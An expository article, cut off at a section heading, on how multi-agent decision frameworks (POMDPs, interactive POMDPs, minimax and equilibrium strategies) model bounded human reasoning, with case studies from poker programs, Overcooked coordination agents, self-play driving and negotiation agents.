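# Modelling bounded human reasoning with rational-agent frameworks: optimality guarantees and human realism

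## Decision frameworks for several agents, and what "bounded" means

Decision theory and game theory model mathematically how an ideally rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain and when other agents are also choosing. Artificial intelligence researchers build these models into programs that play games, control robots and work alongside people. However, people have limited time, memory and knowledge, and often do not choose as the models prescribe. A program that models a person as an ideal reasoner may therefore predict their behaviour wrongly and choose its own actions badly. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how to represent people within these frameworks, and about whether to keep the frameworks at all when people are involved.

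### Expected utility and the POMDP

Most of the frameworks start from expected utility. An agent gives each possible outcome $s$ a number $V(s)$ for how good it is, and estimates the probability $P_a(s)$ that action $a$ leads to that outcome. The rational choice is the action with the largest $\sum_s P_a(s)V(s)$, the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes. For example, a game-show contestant faces two closed doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 points and the other a tiger worth −100. If the contestant has no information about which is which, opening either door has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so it is better to leave both shut.

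If the contestant can listen for a growl first, they face the Tiger problem, a common example of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It comes from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). A POMDP consists of a set of states (tiger left, tiger right), a set of actions (open left, open right, listen), the probabilities with which actions change the state, a set of observations (growl left, growl right), the probability of each observation in each state, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent never sees the state, so it holds a belief, which assigns a probability to every state. It acts on the belief, receives an observation, updates the belief by Bayes' rule, and repeats.

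In the version used in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005), listening subtracts 1 point and the growl comes from the correct side 85 percent of the time. The agent starts at 50–50. One growl from the left raises the probability of "tiger left" to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than losing 1 point to listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to about 0.97 and the expected value of opening the right-hand door to about +6.7. If the second growl came from the right, the agent's belief would return to 50–50.

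An agent that plans further ahead also counts what an observation will be worth later. The value of a belief $b$ is

$$U(b)=\max_a\Big\{\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid a,b)\,U(b')\Big\}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $b'$ is the belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The solution is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The agent can forget the individual growls, because the belief sums up everything in them that matters for the decision.

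### Teams, opponents and equilibrium

A POMDP can represent other agents only as noise in the environment. In the Tiger problem, the agent assumes a fixed probability that someone else opens a door and resets the game. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that this makes growls less informative, since the tiger may have moved between one and the next, and that the agent cannot learn anything about the other player however long they interact. Research on better ways to model other agents has converged on two frameworks, which *Decision Making in Complex Multiagent Contexts* (Doshi, 2012) describes as complementary.

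One of them is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, for a team whose members all receive the same reward. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, illustrate it with a two-agent Tiger problem. The team earns 20 points if both agents open the treasure door together and loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, but it loses 100 if they open different doors, so being wrong together is cheaper than splitting up. Each agent hears only its own growl. With 85 percent accuracy apiece, both hear correctly only 72 percent of the time, and neither learns what the other heard. The convenient belief of the single-agent POMDP is then no longer available. Each agent's policy has to map whole histories of observations to actions, and the number of possible policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. (If the agents could share every observation instantly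 and for free, the problem would shrink back to an ordinary POMDP with one common belief.)

A planner typically solves a Dec-POMDP centrally and then gives each agent its policy. This suits a group of recycling robots, one of Oliehoek and Amato's examples, but it suits a team that includes people less well, because they have not received a policy and may not follow one.

If each agent has its own reward, there is generally no single best joint policy. Theorists usually look instead for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. Suppose a hider puts a coin in one hand and a seeker guesses which. The seeker wins 1 point from the hider for a correct guess and loses 1 point to the hider for a wrong one. In the only equilibrium, both players choose left or right at random with equal probability, and each averages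 zero points.

Suppose the hider is a person who favours the left hand 70 percent of the time. The seeker's best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given prediction of what the other player will do, is to guess left every time, which earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a round. A seeker who keeps to the equilibrium still averages zero. An imitation model, a program trained to copy recorded human choices, averages 0.08 points a round if the people in the records guessed left 60 percent of the time. If the hider then catches on and switches to the right hand for good, the best-responding seeker loses one point every round until it revises its prediction. The imitation model loses an average of 0.2 points a round, and the equilibrium seeker still averages zero.

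Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi criticize equilibrium as a guide to action on two grounds. First, many games have several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Second, an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do if it believes the others may not play their part in it.

### The interactive POMDP and its nested beliefs

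Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's alternative, the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), takes the point of view of one agent, $i$, planning for itself in the presence of another agent, $j$. Agent $i$ is uncertain about $j$ as well as the physical state, so each "interactive state" pairs a physical state with a possible model of $j$: $IS_i = S \times M_j$. Some of these models are crude, such as a fixed frequency for each action. Others, which they call intentional, treat $j$ as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally. Neither agent can directly observe or change the other's model.

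Updating such a belief takes more work than in a POMDP. In the two-player Tiger problem, agent $i$ hears growls and creaks, and the creaks hint at whether the other player, $j$, has opened a door. After each step, $i$ works out from each candidate model what $j$ probably did, and uses those predictions to interpret the growls and creaks it heard. It also has to estimate what $j$ would have heard and how that would have changed $j$'s belief.

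But $j$ may be doing the same, in which case $i$ has beliefs about $j$'s beliefs about $i$'s beliefs, and so on without end. With unlimited nesting, an algorithm can approach the optimal policy but in general can't reach it in finite time. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore build the hierarchy from the bottom. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 models of the other agent. In general, an agent at level $l$ models others up to level $l-1$, so the recursion ends at level 0. This still takes a lot of computation. With at most $M$ models at each level, the work is on the order of solving $M^l$ POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models and three levels.

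An agent of this kind can fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call it only "boundedly optimal". More computing power would not remove this limit entirely. An agent with unbounded optimality would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result that they compare to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

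Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut the nesting off to make the problem computable, not because of evidence about how deeply people think. Above the cut, the agent still updates every probability correctly and maximises without error, so only its depth of reasoning is bounded. They note that an agent's behaviour may also depend on its processor speed and memory, and that including these could make a model more accurate but also more complex, but they leave that to further work. *NestRL* (2026), a method for training robots to adapt to human partners, nevertheless equates finite nesting with a bounded "theory of mind", the capacity to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) likewise lists I-POMDPs among the ways of modelling its higher levels. Others have since fitted I-POMDPs to human choices, and experimental economists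 have a related theory of limited depth, level-k reasoning.

### Normative models, descriptive models and Simon's bounds

A normative model sets out what an ideally rational agent should do, while a descriptive model sets out what people actually do and is judged by how well it predicts their behaviour. The I-POMDP uses what Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call the "descriptive aspect of decision theory" to predict the other agents, and the prescriptive aspect to select the agent's own action. But an intentional model of another agent describes that agent as an ideal reasoner too. Whether this is a good description of a person is an empirical question.

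Half a century before the I-POMDP, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon doubted that people choose by calculating expected utility. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) argued that this would require the chooser to attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently, and know the probability of each outcome under each action, with no room for unforeseen consequences. Simon found a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. His 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, summed up the early form of the alternative: "rationality is bounded when it falls short of omniscience." People do not know all the options, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate all the consequences.

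Simon also used two ideas, search and satisficing, to explain what people do instead. People seldom have a complete list of options, so they look for them one at a time and stop at the first that meets their aspiration level, a standard for what is good enough. The standard rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. One of his examples is a house seller who must accept or refuse each offer as it comes. The optimal rule is to accept any offer above the price the seller could expect by waiting and pricing optimally from then on, but computing that price requires virtually complete information about the probabilities of all future offers. Simon's seller starts with a high asking price and adjusts it in response to the offers received, without calculating any probabilities. Satisficing also shortens the search in chess. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game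 position allow about 10²⁴ variations, and that a player looking for a good move rather than the best one could manage by examining fewer than 100.

"Bounded" here does not mean random or foolish. The economist Gary Becker called any departure from utility maximisation irrational, and Simon noted that this would make bounded rationality irrational by definition. Another economist, George Stigler, added the cost of search to the calculation and maximised utility as before. Simon had shown that this approach was formally equivalent to his own, but he rejected it because the decision maker would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complex for full optimisation. Later theories that treat human thought as the best use of limited computation have to answer this objection.

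Simon also criticised game theory in the lecture. He granted that it had clarified a great deal about conflict and uncertainty, but held that it neither described human behaviour satisfactorily nor, in most cases, gave advice that people or computers could carry out. A planner can instead find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Simon thought neither approach was better in general.

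### Three uses of a model of a person

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of an interaction's history and returns a prediction, such as the agent's next action, goal or general style of play. A program can use such a model in several ways, which people often conflate when they argue about "realistic" models of humans.

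A model of another agent can be used just to predict what that agent will do. Albrecht and Stone mention a tutoring program that models a particular chess player to point out the player's weaknesses. Such a model needs to be accurate about the player's mistakes as well as their good moves. A model that assumes people always act the same way in the same situation, for instance, excludes the slips they make.

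An agent can also use its model of a person to plan a response. Chess programs traditionally assumed an opponent who makes no mistakes and guarded against the worst case, but researchers recognised early that a program could do better by exploiting real players' limitations. Planning can work with a less accurate model than prediction needs. In the coin game, a seeker who thinks the hider favours the left hand 55 percent of the time, when the true figure is 70 percent, still arrives at the same best response. But planning also requires a model that works in situations the agent creates, because the agent's moves change what the person does next, as the hider who switched hands shows.

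Finally, the agent can use the model as a pattern for its own behaviour. Simon suggested in 1955 that the shortcuts people use might guide the design of computers for problems too large to solve exactly. An imitation model does this directly by copying what people do. Accuracy is not enough here, because the behaviour also has to be worth copying. A program that copied the 70-percent hider perfectly would describe that player very well, but it would lose 0.4 points a round to any seeker who noticed the habit. Copying makes more sense where the aim is to fit in with people, or where human shortcuts work well and nobody can compute anything better.

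### How far people depart from the optimal model

*Humans depart from optimal computational models of interactive decision-making during competition* (Steixner-Kumar, Rusch and colleagues, 2022) compared people's play in the Tiger problem with the corresponding POMDP and I-POMDP. All 182 participants began with the solo game, in which growls were 70 percent accurate. Fifty-eight played for the traditional stakes of +10 and −100. Some of them felt they could never make up for a single encounter with the tiger, so the researchers changed the stakes to +20 and −50 for the other 124.

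Everyone then played in pairs, half cooperating and half competing. On every turn, each player predicted the partner's action, chose to listen or open a door, and then received a hint about what the partner had done that was 80 percent accurate. Cooperating players scored the most when both opened the correct door together, which earned them 20 points each. A competing player scored the most by opening the correct door while the other player opened the wrong one, which gave the first player +45 points and the other −60.

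For the paired game, the researchers used two I-POMDP agents. Both reasoned at level 1, which means they assumed their partner had no model of them. One planned one step ahead and the other planned two. Each received the same growls and creaks as the human participant. The table gives the average number of times people and models listened before opening a door. Both paired games used the changed stakes.

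| Game | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, traditional stakes | 4.82 | 7.20 |
| Alone, changed stakes | 3.82 | 2.82 |
| Paired, cooperating | 5.16 | 1.92 (one step), 3.91 (two steps) |
| Paired, competing | 3.23 | 2.15 (one step), 5.98 (two steps) |

People playing alone listened too few times when the penalty for opening the tiger's door was very large and too many times when it was smaller. The change in penalty shifted the optimal number of listens by more than four and the human number by one. People seem to have responded to the stakes in the right direction but far too weakly, so neither impatience nor caution alone explains both results.

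In pairs, participants earned less than the models only when they competed. The one-step model outscored competing participants by 34 to 71 points over the experiment, and the two-step model by 52 to 87 (95 percent confidence intervals). Under cooperation, people did as well as the two-step model and slightly better than the one-step model, though the latter difference (p = 0.015) would not meet the stricter threshold of 0.006 that the researchers used to compare the two contexts. Competing players opened the correct door 71 percent of the time and correctly predicted their partner's actions 81 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 91 percent for cooperating players. As the sessions went on, cooperating pairs opened doors together more often, and competing players became harder to predict.

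Steixner-Kumar and colleagues think that competitors treated the game as a race to the door, whereas the models kept gathering evidence. This explanation fits the comparison with the two-step model. It fits poorly with the one-step model, which listened less than the competing participants but still opened the correct door more often and scored higher.

The "optimal" policy is also only an approximation. An exact solution of the I-POMDP was out of reach, so the researchers stopped at level 1 and looked at most two steps ahead, in a game where people often listened five times before acting. Looking one step further nearly tripled the model's listening under competition, from 2.15 to 5.98, and the human figure of 3.23 lies between the two. The gap between people and the optimum therefore depends a good deal on how far ahead the model looks. A firmer difference is that people gathered more evidence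 when they cooperated than when they competed, while both models did the opposite.

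## The case for keeping the optimal agent

People depart from the optimal model so unevenly that a designer might prefer an agent that can succeed without a model of people. Such an agent exists for games between two players with directly opposed interests, and programs built on this principle have beaten top professionals at poker. But in most tasks that people and machines might share, their interests are not directly opposed, and since 2019 much of the debate has been about whether a similar agent can work when the two are on the same side.

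### A guarantee that holds against anyone

Suppose an agent chooses U or D and a person chooses L or R, each without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the points the agent wins from the person, so the game is zero-sum.

| | Person plays L | Person plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays U | 2 | −1 |
| Agent plays D | −1 | 1 |

If the agent plays U with probability $p$, it averages $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ points against L and $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$ points against R. Playing U more often helps against L and hurts against R. Both averages equal 0.2 at $p=0.4$. An agent that plays U at random 40 percent of the time therefore averages 0.2 points a round whether the person plays L, R or any mixture of the two, however the person chooses between them.

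The agent cannot secure more than this, because the person can reply by playing L 40 percent of the time. U then earns the agent 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, and D earns it −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2, so nothing the agent does will raise its average. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 establishes that the two limits coincide in every finite two-player zero-sum game:

$$\max_x\min_y\; x^{\top}Ay\;=\;\min_y\max_x\; x^{\top}Ay\;=\;v$$

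Here $A$ is the table of payoffs, and $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities with which the agent and the person choose their actions. The left-hand side is the highest average payoff the agent can secure against the most damaging reply, and the right-hand side is the lowest to which the person can hold the agent. Both sides equal $v$, the value of the game. A strategy that secures $v$ has a minimax guarantee, and in these games it is also the agent's part of a Nash equilibrium.

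The agent can work out the 40 percent from the table alone, without estimating the person's beliefs, habits or depth of reasoning. A deeper reasoner can surprise an I-POMDP agent, but deeper reasoning doesn't help against an agent that plays U at random 40 percent of the time.

The guarantee has a price. Suppose the person plays L 60 percent of the time. U now earns 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points a round and D earns −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2. An agent that noticed would play U every time and average 0.8. The minimax agent averages 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.2, as it always does, and leaves 0.6 points a round on the table. Collecting the extra money carries the same risk as in the coin game: an agent that always plays U loses a point every round if the person switches to R. (Strategies in between give up part of the guarantee for part of the gain.)

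In this game the minimax agent cannot profit from the person's mistakes, because L and R give the person the same average payoff against it. Larger games also contain options that are worse for the person. If the person had a third option that gave the agent 1 point whatever the agent did, the minimax strategy would stay the same, but a person who chose that option one round in ten would raise the agent's average from 0.2 to 0.28. The agent gains these points without trying to exploit mistakes, and such gains are large in poker.

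### What the guarantee achieved in poker

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) computed a near-perfect strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. Their program, Cepheus, learned by playing against copies of itself. At each decision, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much more each alternative would have earned than the strategy it played. Game theorists call this total "regret". The algorithm then chooses alternatives with high regret more often. In two-player zero-sum games, algorithms of this family approach a Nash equilibrium as the regrets shrink.

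The computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines. Bowling and colleagues then measured the strategy's exploitability, the average amount by which it falls short of the game's value against an opponent who plays the perfect counter-strategy. It was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. An opponent who played that counter-strategy for 12 hours a day for 70 years would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind.

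The researchers also put Cepheus online, where it won an average of 170 thousandths of a big blind per hand from visitors over 3.56 million hands. Many visitors were casual players who quit before finishing a 100-hand match, so the researchers looked separately at the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands. They ranked these players on half of their hands and measured them on the other half, so that lucky players would not be mistaken for strong ones. The top fifth still lost 87 thousandths per hand, more than the 50 that a professional typically hopes to win from a weaker opponent.

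Cepheus also played earlier poker programs, and the results show how much money an equilibrium agent fails to win. Hyperborean 2009 would lose 441 thousandths of a big blind per hand to its best response, but it lost only 19 to Cepheus. Cepheus won less than a tenth of the available money from seven of the eight earlier programs whose exploitability the researchers could compute. But a best response requires complete knowledge of the opponent's strategy, which nobody can get from watching a few thousand hands, so the practical loss is smaller than these figures suggest.

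Two-player poker with unrestricted bets has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many to solve in the same way. Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus, described in *Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2017), first solved a simplified game that grouped similar bets and hands together. During play, it computed a finer strategy for the current situation. Earlier programs had done this by assuming that the opponent had followed the simplified solution up to that point, so an opponent could exploit them by playing differently. Libratus used a method that does not need this assumption. If the program's estimates of what the opponent could win are off by at most $\Delta$, the finer strategy is at most $2\Delta$ more exploitable than the best one available.

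The poker program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands without training on any human games. It used the professionals' bets only to decide which gaps in its own strategy to fill. Simon's complaint that game theory seldom gives usable advice no longer holds for two-player poker.

Not every program that aims at an equilibrium has this guarantee. Many older programs computed an equilibrium of a simplified poker game and used it to play the real one. *DeepStack* (2017), the paper on another no-limit program, reports that a fairly crude best-response test could win four times as much from these older programs as from a player who folded every hand, but lost heavily to DeepStack.

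### Where the proof stops

The theorem covers two players whose interests are exactly opposed. With a third player, an equilibrium strategy may no longer protect the agent. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker*, illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing around the ring is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player separately computes one and takes a place in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because equilibrium strategies that the players choose independently still form an equilibrium together.

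Brown and Sandholm built a six-player poker program, Pluribus, without a proof to support it. Pluribus learned by self-play and did not adapt to its opponents' habits. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where they developed it, Pluribus beat a pool of 13 professionals over 10,000 hands, facing five of them at a time. Self-play can evidently work well in games the theorem does not cover. However, six-player poker is still a contest and gives its players little reason to help one another.

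Cooperation is a greater difficulty. If both players receive the points shown in the table above, the game has two obvious equilibria: U with L, which gives each player 2 points, and D with R, which gives each player 1. Playing U 40 percent of the time still secures an average of 0.2 points per round against anyone, but that is far less than the 2 points each player could earn. An agent that always plays U earns 2 points per round with a person who plays L, but loses 1 point per round with a person who has settled on R. To do well, the agent has to know or learn something about the person.

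### Overcooked and the first reply

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, mainly objected to agents that ignore human behaviour because a person's mistakes can hurt these agents in cooperative tasks. They compared two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, it expects 8 points but a mistake reduces this to 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

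The researchers tested the idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Both receive 20 points for each soup. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others within a small population that learned together. They also recorded people playing with each other, built an imitation model from about 16 games per kitchen, and trained another agent to cooperate with that model.

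Sixty people then played, each with one type of agent, in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen they acted as if everyone would walk clockwise, say, and kept bumping into a person coming the other way until the person gave in. In another kitchen they waited at one pot for soup while the person was filling the other.

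This was evidence that even a crude model of people was better than none. Carroll and colleagues raised another explanation, that the imitation model might have helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations, whether or not they resembled human play. They thought this unlikely, since training within a population had not helped. But they suggested that training an agent across many different kitchens might force it to learn more general habits, and that self-play might then work better.

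*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) also uses variety, but in the training partners. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 self-play agents separately from different random starting points. Because these agents never play together, they settle on different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers save each agent at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to get the best average score with them, so it has to adapt to partners whose behaviour is fixed.

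In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent tested, including one trained with an imitation model, as in Carroll's method. Participants also preferred this agent, though their preference for it over the imitation-trained agent was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047).

The partially trained partners were essential. When the researchers paired their agent with an imitation model as a stand-in for a person, the two made 10.6 deliveries per game. Without untrained and half-trained partners in the agent's training, that fell to 4.7. The human participants spent much of their time standing still, which fully trained agents rarely do but poorly trained ones do often. Fictitious Co-Play therefore allows for human clumsiness by training the agent with a wide range of clumsy artificial partners, without measuring how clumsy people actually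 are.

The comparison was with one simple use of human data. The imitation model learned from 12,000 time steps per kitchen, fewer than the 18,000 that Carroll and colleagues had used. Strouse and colleagues suggested that combining varied partners with human-like ones might do better than using either kind alone.

### New kitchens as well as new partners

Agents of this kind had learned to cooperate with unfamiliar partners only in kitchens where they had trained. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) followed a proposal from Carroll's group and trained an agent by self-play alone in kitchens drawn from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts.

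They attribute the earlier failures to self-play having opposite effects in competition and cooperation. In a zero-sum game, each copy gains by finding the other's weaknesses, so training keeps producing new problems. In a cooperative game, once both copies have settled on a convention, neither gains by trying another, and they stop learning about alternatives. Constantly changing the kitchen makes it harder to rely on a fixed routine such as "go to the third square from the left".

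Eighty people played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens, 40 in each. Jha's agent had never trained in either kitchen, but it scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play and ordinary self-play agents that had. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained in both. E3T is a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner's moves and learns to predict them. Participants rated Jha's agent as more adaptive and less frustrating than the other agents, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues think it sometimes lost points by accommodating people who were playing badly. In 100 new kitchens with artificial partners, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero.

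Training in many kitchens does not fully replace training with many partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jha's method in a simpler task where two agents must meet at one of two goals. When the goals were in new places, agents trained this way did well with familiar partners but much worse with unfamiliar ones. They had still developed private conventions about where to go, despite training in many environments.

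Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They trained six self-play agents across many generated kitchens, saved them at early, middle and late stages, and trained a new agent with all these partners in many kitchens. They also trained the new agent's network to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner is about to do. Then 73 people played with the new agent and with agents from five other methods, in two kitchens that the new agent had not trained in. The new agent had the highest average score, and participants rated it the most adaptive.

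Although the agent trained without human data, its network learned a rough model of its partner. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of a partner's skill loosely matched how experienced at Overcooked people said they were. In one situation that the researchers examined in detail, the agent played differently with weak and strong partners. With a weak partner, it put its onion where it would complete at least one soup. With a strong one, it used the nearer pot and relied on the partner to fill the other. An agent can therefore benefit from modelling its human partner without training on recorded human behaviour.

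Another experiment, in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Agents trained with varied, suboptimal partners worked better with 40 human players and collided with them less.

These results overturn the conclusion many readers drew from the 2019 study, that an agent needs human data to cooperate with people in Overcooked. They leave open whether human data would help, because neither Jha's group nor Zhang's had people play with an agent trained on human games. Zhang's study also left out E3T, the only method that had outscored Jha's agent when playing with people.

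### Driving learned by self-play

Driving is a harder case than Overcooked because road users have their own destinations and need to avoid one another. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a system called Gigaflow to train a driving policy without human demonstrations. *SHRED* (2026), which presents a later method of the same kind, describes Gigaflow as a single policy that controls cars, pedestrians and cyclists together. Copies of the policy behave differently mainly because of extra inputs. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites Gigaflow as a demonstration that "robust and naturalistic driving" can emerge from self-play.

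*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) built on Gigaflow's ideas to train policies for the Estonian city of Tartu, and tested them on two standard driving benchmarks. The policies turned from the correct lane and got through intersections without collisions in constructed scenarios. But they fell short of Gigaflow's performance, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other cars to cooperate. The last fault resembles the one in the ring-shaped kitchen, since a policy trained only with copies of itself can come to rely on others making room.

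Training on more varied roads greatly reduces collisions. In one of the two tests in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the collision rate fell from 47 percent after self-play on 10 maps to 10 percent after 1,000 maps and 8 percent after 50,000. Human data also helped when maps were scarce. With 100 maps, adding half an hour of human driving cut the rate from 35 to 22 percent, though adding three hours helped slightly less. Increasing the number of maps from 100 to 1,000 without any human data reduced collisions more than either amount of human driving did, to 10 percent.

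A low collision rate in simulation does not show how well such a car would interact with people. *SPACeR* (2025), which presents a method for keeping self-play drivers close to human behaviour, warns that a policy trained only to maximise its reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

### What varied training guarantees

Training with varied partners maximises an average. For an agent's strategy $\pi_C$ and a pool of training partners $P$, the quantity is

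$$J(\pi_C)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim P}\big[S(\pi,\pi_C)\big]$$

where $S$ is the team's score. The minimax guarantee holds against every possible opponent, but a high value of $J$ does not even ensure a good result with every partner in the pool. Strouse's agent trained with 96 partners. If such an agent scored zero with one of them and equally well with all the others, it would lose only about 1 percent of its average. For a person unlike anyone in the pool, a high average implies nothing at all.

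Designers cannot fix this by maximising the worst case, as a poker program does. In one of the standard Overcooked kitchens, a wall separates the cooks and neither can make and serve soup alone. If the partner stands still, every agent scores zero, so all agents are equally good by the worst-case standard. A useful guarantee has to exclude some partners as too unlikely to matter, which requires a judgement about how people behave.

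Trained agents can fail badly with partners unlike those they trained with. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with artificial partners that each did only part of the job in Overcooked. One partner loaded the pot but never started it or served anything. With this partner, the self-play agent fetched dishes about 22 times a game, never started the pot and delivered no soup. Fictitious Co-Play also delivered none, despite its varied training. Few people would play so narrowly, but a person might well expect the agent to start the pot.

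A pool that varies in skill and convention may also fail to cover differences in what people want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and sets out to make tomato soup. The paper found that a Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and added onions to the pot, producing mixed soups that nobody had ordered and that earned nothing. All of the agent's training partners had learned from the same reward, so it had never met one with a different aim.

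Strouse and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method needs a known, fixed reward, and they write that it offers "no guarantees" that the agent will serve its partner's preferences, intentions or welfare. As one remedy, they propose using data on people's preferences to adjust and screen the trained agents before anyone uses them.

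## The case that equilibrium agents fail when people take part

Both cooks in Overcooked earn the same points for every soup, whereas the two sides in a negotiation want different things. Both sides still lose if they fail to agree, so the minimax guarantee doesn't apply either. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviews the agents that Kraus and her collaborators built to negotiate with people, and reports that those playing an equilibrium strategy mostly did badly.

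### The argument

An equilibrium strategy is the best one available if the other players play their parts of the same equilibrium, but people often do not. They make mistakes, social and cultural factors influence them, and the same person may decide differently in similar situations. In a two-player zero-sum game, these departures cannot lower the agent's expected payoff below the value of the game. In bargaining and teamwork, however, they can leave both sides worse off and change which strategy would earn the agent the most. A proof that a strategy is optimal among ideal players therefore does not show how well it will do with people.

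The ultimatum game is a simple example. An agent proposes how to divide 10 points with a person, who can accept the division or leave both with nothing. An ideal responder would accept a single point, so in equilibrium the agent offers one and keeps nine. People often reject such offers as unfair. If they accept one point a quarter of the time and four points nine times in ten, offering one earns the agent an average of 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 points, while offering four earns 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

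Several of the equilibrium agents that Kraus describes use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which designers compute by working backwards from the end of the game. It specifies a move after every history, including those with mistakes, so it avoids the objection that an equilibrium doesn't specify what to do once somebody deviates. But designers compute each move on the assumption that play will be ideal from then on, however many mistakes the person has already made.

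Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, write more broadly about mixed-agent groups, which contain both people and programs. They argue that realistic models of human decision-making have required changes to every step of an agent's cycle of acting, observing, updating its beliefs and deciding. They also cite early research showing that designers have to build in the ability to collaborate from the start. Outside the laboratory, people follow several plans at once, mix steps from different plans, and do things that are redundant or wrong. In negotiation, traits such as altruism and selfishness affect which offers people accept, and Gal and Grosz report that agents that account for these traits outperform equilibrium strategies.

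The argument shows only that the proof does not apply. A strategy can still do well without a proof, as the six-player poker program Pluribus did. Whether equilibrium agents fail with people is an empirical question, and experiments have had mixed results.

### An agent that never compromised

*Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations* (Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues, 2007) models a 1995 dispute between Canada and Spain over a turbot fishery in the North Atlantic. Two negotiators exchange offers, requests and threats before a deadline. Either side can walk out, with uncertain consequences, and if the deadline passes without a deal, the status quo takes effect. The researchers work backwards from the deadline to find the agreements that both sides should prefer to walking out or waiting. The equilibrium agent proposes whichever of these agreements is best for itself, accepts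 only offers that meet the same conditions, and does not respond to threats.

The equilibrium agreement stayed the same throughout the talks, so the agent never compromised. Kraus reports that in preliminary experiments the human negotiators became frustrated and the talks often ended without a deal.

The researchers kept the equilibrium as a starting point and added rules by hand to create a revised agent, EQH. It can open with a more demanding offer than it expects to settle for, and can accept somewhat less than its equilibrium payoff. It treats threats as signs that the person may walk out, and walks out first if that would give it a higher payoff than letting the person do so. With this added flexibility, EQH scored significantly higher than people did when playing Spain, and about the same when playing Canada. The two sides' combined payoff was also higher than when two people negotiated,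 because people often settled on one deal when another would have been better for both.

### Learning what people accept

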